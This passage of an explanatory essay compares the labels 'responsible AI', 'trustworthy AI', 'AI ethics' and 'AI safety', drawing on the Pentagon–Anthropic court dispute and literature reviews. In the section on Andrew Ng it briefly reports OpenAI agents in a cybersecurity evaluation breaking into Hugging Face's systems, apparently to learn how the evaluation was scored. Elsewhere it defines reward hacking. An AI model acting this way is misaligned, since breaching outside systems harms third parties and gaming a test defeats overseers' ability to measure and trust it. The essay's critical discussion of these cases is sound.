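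If the university owned all the necessary rights, it could give the army a separate licence without the ban. A company that had adapted the model under the RAIL could not, because it would have to pass the restriction on. The army might doubt that a court would enforce the clause, but the memorandum calls for models free of such limits, whether or not they are enforceable.

The dispute between the department and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, is a real case of this conflict, although Claude does not have a RAIL. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The agencies' terms of use were much looser than a RAIL's ban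 on warfare, and by January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations.

That autumn, the department asked Anthropic to remove its remaining restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. The argument about reliability is close to the department's own 2020 principle, which calls for testing a system for each defined use.

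Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that other vendors had never raised such concerns. Google, which had dropped its weapons pledge a year earlier, was already supplying a version of its Gemini model to the department. Anthropic refused the terms on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and in early March the department formally designated the company a supply chain risk.

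Two courts then reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, the California court accepted that the department was free to choose another vendor, but found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had misused a procurement statute. It also found that the company could not technically enforce its limits or directly see how the department used Claude.

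On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), the majority read a 2018 law to cover anyone who might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work, even someone with good intentions. Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the department cannot use old versions forever. This is the department's strongest argument, because it applies even if Anthropic cannot switch Claude off.

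Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deception and subversion, not a contractor that openly enforced its own restrictions. She also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law stands until a court rules otherwise.

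## How the label differs from "trustworthy AI", "AI ethics" and "AI safety"

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about what responsible conduct required, but each side's position was clear. Much writing about AI is less clear because people use "responsible", "trustworthy", "ethical" and "safe" AI as if they meant the same thing.

### How the labels get mixed up

Reyes-Cruz and colleagues examined systematic reviews to find out what researchers mean by "Responsible AI". They searched four databases for reviews published between 2013 and May 2024, screened 555 papers and kept 12, on subjects ranging from dentistry to auditing. Five of the 12 gave no definition, although all 12 were written as if readers knew what the term involved. In some, Responsible AI was another name for ethical or trustworthy AI. In others it was one part of them, or a broader term covering fairness, privacy and other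 principles. "Responsible" had five meanings: accountable when something goes wrong, committed as an organisation to society, guided by a set of principles, sensible in using AI, and motivated to follow the rules.

Twelve reviews are a small sample, and five of them are about education or healthcare. But one of the 12, a catalogue of good practice, helps explain why the confusion persists. It searched for "responsible" as well as "ethics", "trust" and their variants. Anyone who gathers papers under all of these names is likely to conclude that the names refer to the same subject.

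Göllner, Tropmann-Frick and Brumen tried to define Responsible AI in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence: A Structured Literature Review* (2024). Only five of the 254 papers they examined from 2020 and 2021 set out what makes AI responsible, so they also collected definitions of trustworthy, ethical and human-centred AI, which they treated as similar terms, and combined the results. They defined Responsible AI as human-centred AI that earns users' trust by making decisions ethically, explains those decisions, and protects privacy through secure design.

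This definition cannot separate the labels, because it treats "trustworthy" and "ethical" first as near-synonyms of "responsible" and then as components of it. A system could in theory be trustworthy without being responsible, but the usual definitions of trustworthy AI already include privacy, security and explanation, so it is hard to think of an example. Göllner and colleagues made this outcome likely by the way they searched for papers. They looked for papers that mentioned privacy together with ethics, explanation or trust, so four of the definition's components were already search terms, and they did not search for the word "responsible".

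The size of the field also depends on the choice of label. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible AI*, gathered 17,799 articles by searching for words such as "safety", "fairness" and "privacy". Only 380 of them, about 2%, used the term "responsible AI".

Even the words that the labels share can mislead. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied how AI researchers use the vocabulary of trustworthy AI. In the papers it reviewed, half used "bias" to mean unfair discrimination and half used it to mean a technical component of an algorithm. An official who counts papers on bias to see whether hiring software is getting fairer would include many that have nothing to do with fairness.

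Comparing lists of values will therefore not separate the labels. It helps more to ask what each one describes.

### Trustworthy AI

"Trustworthy AI" describes a system. Its best-known definition comes from a group of 52 experts set up by the European Commission, who presented their guidelines in April 2019 after receiving more than 500 comments on a draft. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), such a system is lawful, ethical and robust, and robustness covers its social surroundings as well as its engineering. The group added seven requirements:

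- control and oversight by people
- security, accuracy and a fallback plan in case something goes wrong
- protection of personal data and sound management of all data
- openness about how the system works and what it cannot do
- no unfair bias, and access for disabled people
- benefit to society and the environment, including future generations
- accountability, with audits and a way for people to seek redress

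Most of the EU list would fit easily into Microsoft's six Responsible AI principles. It differs from the academic sense of Responsible AI in where an assessor starts. Someone using the EU list to assess software that ranks job applicants would start with the software, checking whether a recruiter can overrule it, whether it favours men and whether a rejected applicant can get an explanation. The academic sense would have them start with the people, asking who decided that past hires were the right standard and who has to answer for the result. The two approaches overlap on accountability, which the EU group counts as a requirement for systems although the duty falls on people.

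The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group, called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy, in a commentary excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. He still thought the guidelines were the best in the world on the subject, though he was not proud of the compromise.

Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, explain the reasoning behind this objection. To be trustworthy, something must have the right motives, goodwill or a sense of moral obligation towards the person who trusts it. AI systems have none of these, so they can be neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, just as a number cannot have a colour.

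Zanotti and colleagues reply that trust in a person depends on motives, while trust in an AI system depends on its reliability and on ethical features of its design and use, such as fairness, transparency and respect for people's autonomy. They keep the same word because both kinds of trust require reliability and something more, and both matter when a person is exposed to risk. Their example is software that detects skin cancer. It may do as well as doctors in tests, yet some programs of this kind perform significantly worse on dark skin. "Reliable" can describe the test results, but a broader word is needed for everything else that patients have reason to care about.

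The reply works if "trustworthy AI" is a technical term with a published list of requirements, but less well if the phrase has its ordinary meaning. Zanotti and colleagues give the example of trusting a coworker to hold a ladder, which is reassuring partly because the coworker has a moral duty not to let go on purpose. The skin-cancer software has no such duty, but the people who trained, tested and sold it do, so asking what justifies trust in the software soon leads to the question of who is responsible.

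"Responsible AI" is open to the same objection, since software cannot bear responsibility. Reyes-Cruz and colleagues therefore suggest "AI made responsibly" instead. The equivalent for the EU's label, "AI made by trustworthy people", would leave out the qualities of the system, which were the reason for the list.

### AI ethics

AI ethics is the study of what is right and wrong in making and using AI, and its researchers can leave questions open. Responsible AI is usually a practical programme. Roughly, Zhang and colleagues say that AI ethics describes the right things people expect of AI, and that Responsible AI is the plan for achieving them.

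An ethicist looking at the hiring software might ask whether a company should let a machine rank people at all. They might also ask whether fairness means selecting men and women at equal rates or making equally few mistakes about each. A Responsible AI team with a launch date has to choose a measure of fairness and decide how large a gap to allow. This may be one reason companies were more comfortable with the word "responsible" than "ethical".

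The boundaries between these labels are blurry. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), AI ethics developed as a field from the mid-2010s around principles such as fairness, transparency and accountability, and pays particular attention to the people AI affects. Many of its researchers build audits and tools.

*A Mulching Proposal*, a satire by Keyes and colleagues about turning elderly people into food, shows what can go wrong when practitioners leave out the open questions. An invented company's algorithm picks out old people with few social ties, and drones collect them. Keyes and colleagues, posing as helpful consultants, audit the algorithm for fairness and find that it selects 44.6% of the white men in the test data but only 1.1% of the white non-binary people. After the engineers add data on 3,000 more people, the rate for every group is between 41% and 57%. The system becomes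 fairer by selecting far more people from the other groups, while the rate for white men stays the same.

The consultants then make it accountable. Each person has ten seconds to object, and anyone who does speaks with a human operator. Relatives have 30 days to appeal, and if they win, the company provides another elderly person at a discount. For transparency, the drone reads out the factors behind the decision, including how many birthday cards the person received.

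These changes improve how the company selects people but don't address whether it should be killing them. Keyes and colleagues make this point in their discussion, where they imagine critics complaining that the paper treats a moral problem as a fault in implementation.

This test does not cleanly separate AI ethics from Responsible AI. Fairness, accountability and transparency were AI ethics' own framework, and one of the field's main conferences is named after them. Some versions of Responsible AI would also do better than the consultants did. Under RRI, developers consider whether an innovation is desirable in the first place, and a responsive team can abandon a product. Microsoft's rules would at least send this product to the Sensitive Uses reviewers, since it causes physical injury. The EU's definition of trustworthy AI rules it out as unlawful, but that protection would end if the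 product became legal. The Pentagon's 2026 definition has the same weakness.

*Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the original satire, applies the same joke to alignment. Alignment is work on making AI systems act in line with human values, and one branch of it tries to make language models reflect the values of different communities. The paper describes a product that adjusts its choice of victims to local preferences and earns a safety certificate for doing so. One satisfied resident is glad to have "a say in how the AI decides to kill". A safety test, like a fairness audit, can miss the main question of whether the system should kill people at all.

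### AI safety

In its broad sense, "AI safety" covers any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) calls this definition simple and appealing but notes that it conflicts with how many safety researchers and organisations talk. They often describe their goal as preventing catastrophes from future systems, which is the narrow sense. Hiring software that discriminates against women is a safety problem only in the broad sense.

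Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the narrow use of "AI safety" to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the danger a superintelligent AI could pose to human survival. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* later turned these worries into a technical programme. The problems it covers include harmful side effects, systems that behave badly in unfamiliar conditions, and "reward hacking", in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted.

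Roytburg and Miller also describe how the two fields explain failure. Safety researchers often look for a badly specified goal and try to specify or supervise it better. Ethics researchers look at the institutions around the system and at whose interests the goal served. If the hiring software favours men, a safety researcher might say that "resembles past hires" was a poor stand-in for "will do the job well". An ethics researcher might add that the company chose that measure because it was cheap, and that rejected applicants had no say in the choice.

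The meaning of "safety" also changes with fashion. *Alignment and safety, part one*, an essay by a founding research director of the UK government's AI institute, quotes a researcher who said they worked on alignment and "not that crazy safety stuff". The essay adds that the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

Outsiders can easily miss the division. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) recalls a 2022 talk by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had recently joined OpenAI to work on safety. Months earlier, Aaronson had thought that "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less synonyms, but he had since learned that the two communities "despise each other".

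### Andrew Ng's case against "AI safety"

The computer scientist Andrew Ng wants people to stop saying "AI safety" and say "responsible AI" instead. He made the case in a letter of February 2025, *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”*, after US Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety. Ng's argument runs as follows:

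1. Some applications of AI are harmful, such as sexual deepfakes, misinformation and unsafe medical diagnoses, and people should put a stop to them.
2. Some products are unsafe because of how they are built. An unsafe aeroplane is likely to have an accident even with a skilled and attentive pilot.
3. AI is different. It is a general-purpose technology, like a laptop, and whether it does harm depends on how someone uses it.
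4. "AI safety" presupposes that the technology itself can be unsafe, and so draws attention away from its applications.
5. "Responsible AI" reminds people that they have a duty not to build harmful applications or misuse good ones.
6. Language shapes thought, so changing the term would lead to better decisions and bring the benefits of AI sooner.

Ng is right that "responsible" points to people, and this is the label's main advantage. The weak part of his argument is the comparison with a laptop. His aeroplane example suggests a good test of that comparison, which is whether the product can do serious harm when a competent user does nothing wrong. AI systems sometimes can. A careful doctor may use skin-cancer software exactly as its makers intended and still miss a tumour on dark skin because of the data they trained it on. Ng includes unsafe diagnoses in his list of harmful applications,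 but in a case like this the fault lies in how the makers built the product.

The comparison is even weaker for agents, which choose many of their own steps. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. The evaluator METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

Ng could reply that these are still failures of particular applications, and that a company is responsible for the agents it runs. That would settle who should answer for the harm, but someone would still have to work out why the system behaved as it did and how to stop it happening again, whatever that work is called. Using a word like "safety" doesn't condemn a whole technology either, since people talk about aviation safety without supposing that every aeroplane is dangerous.

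Ng also believes that the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley wasted time on "science-fiction" fears and slowed European AI development without making anyone safer. He gives no evidence for the slowdown. His choice of words partly reflects which risks he thinks deserve attention, so someone who takes loss of control seriously has little reason to accept it.

### Whether safety belongs under Responsible AI

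"Responsible AI" can also serve as a broader term that includes both AI ethics and AI safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, use it for technical and social efforts to make AI safe, ethical and beneficial. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) likewise places an ethics community and a safety community inside a single Responsible AI community. A practical argument for this usage is that the two fields share problems, including opaque systems and weak governance, and researchers who ignore each other may solve the same problem twice.

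So far the two groups under the umbrella have rarely engaged with each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. Only 59 papers tried to bridge the fields, and 32 attacked the other one. The 95.4% figure probably exaggerates the hostility, because they define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scoring also counts papers that had no reason to mention the other field.

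Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers from 12 conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either AI ethics or AI safety. Yet 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields, so researchers' interests seem more mixed than their choice of co-authors.

Other people object to merging the terms. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, criticised the widening of "AI safety" to cover questions such as which ethnicities an image generator should show. He called the confusion of terms "purposeful" and "totally absurd", and said that existential risk to civilisation was obviously a different matter.

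His complaint applies at least as well to "responsible AI", which has no narrow sense reserved for catastrophe. A company could publish a long Responsible AI report about fairness and privacy, and a reader might assume that somebody had also checked whether its most capable model could help to make a biological weapon. Microsoft includes such checks in its programme, but a company can use the label without doing them.

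Critics of AI safety make the reverse complaint. As Roytburg and Miller summarise it, attention to unlikely future disasters takes money and talent away from harms that marginalised people already suffer. Both complaints are plausible, but we can't tell from the co-authorship figures or the engagement scores whether a label affects funding. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that the quarrel increasingly shapes how governments and companies define responsible AI, and therefore which risks they put first. If they are right, using "responsible AI" as an umbrella term will not end the dispute, because the two sides will argue over what it covers.

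Politics can change the labels too. In February 2025, in the same week as Vance's speech, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Companies also change the labels. Semafor reports that Google moved 90% of its Responsible Innovation team, an AI ethics group, into a team called Trust and Safety.

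The table gives the typical use of each label, and all four have exceptions.

| Label | What it describes | Main question | Harms it usually covers | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI | The conduct of people and organisations that make, release or use AI | Who has to answer for this system, and have they taken enough care? | Whatever the organisation's own rules list, often bias, loss of privacy and misuse | Companies, governments, armed forces, licensors, researchers |
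| Trustworthy AI | A system | Does this system merit trust? | Unlawful, unfair, unexplained or unreliable results | EU institutions, standards bodies, computer scientists |
| AI ethics | A field of study | What is right, and should anyone build this at all? | Injustice and other harms that people already suffer | Philosophers, social scientists, computer scientists |
| AI safety | A field of mostly technical research | How could this system cause harm, and what would prevent it? | Broad use: any harm from AI. Narrow use: catastrophe and loss of control | AI developers, government institutes, technical researchers |
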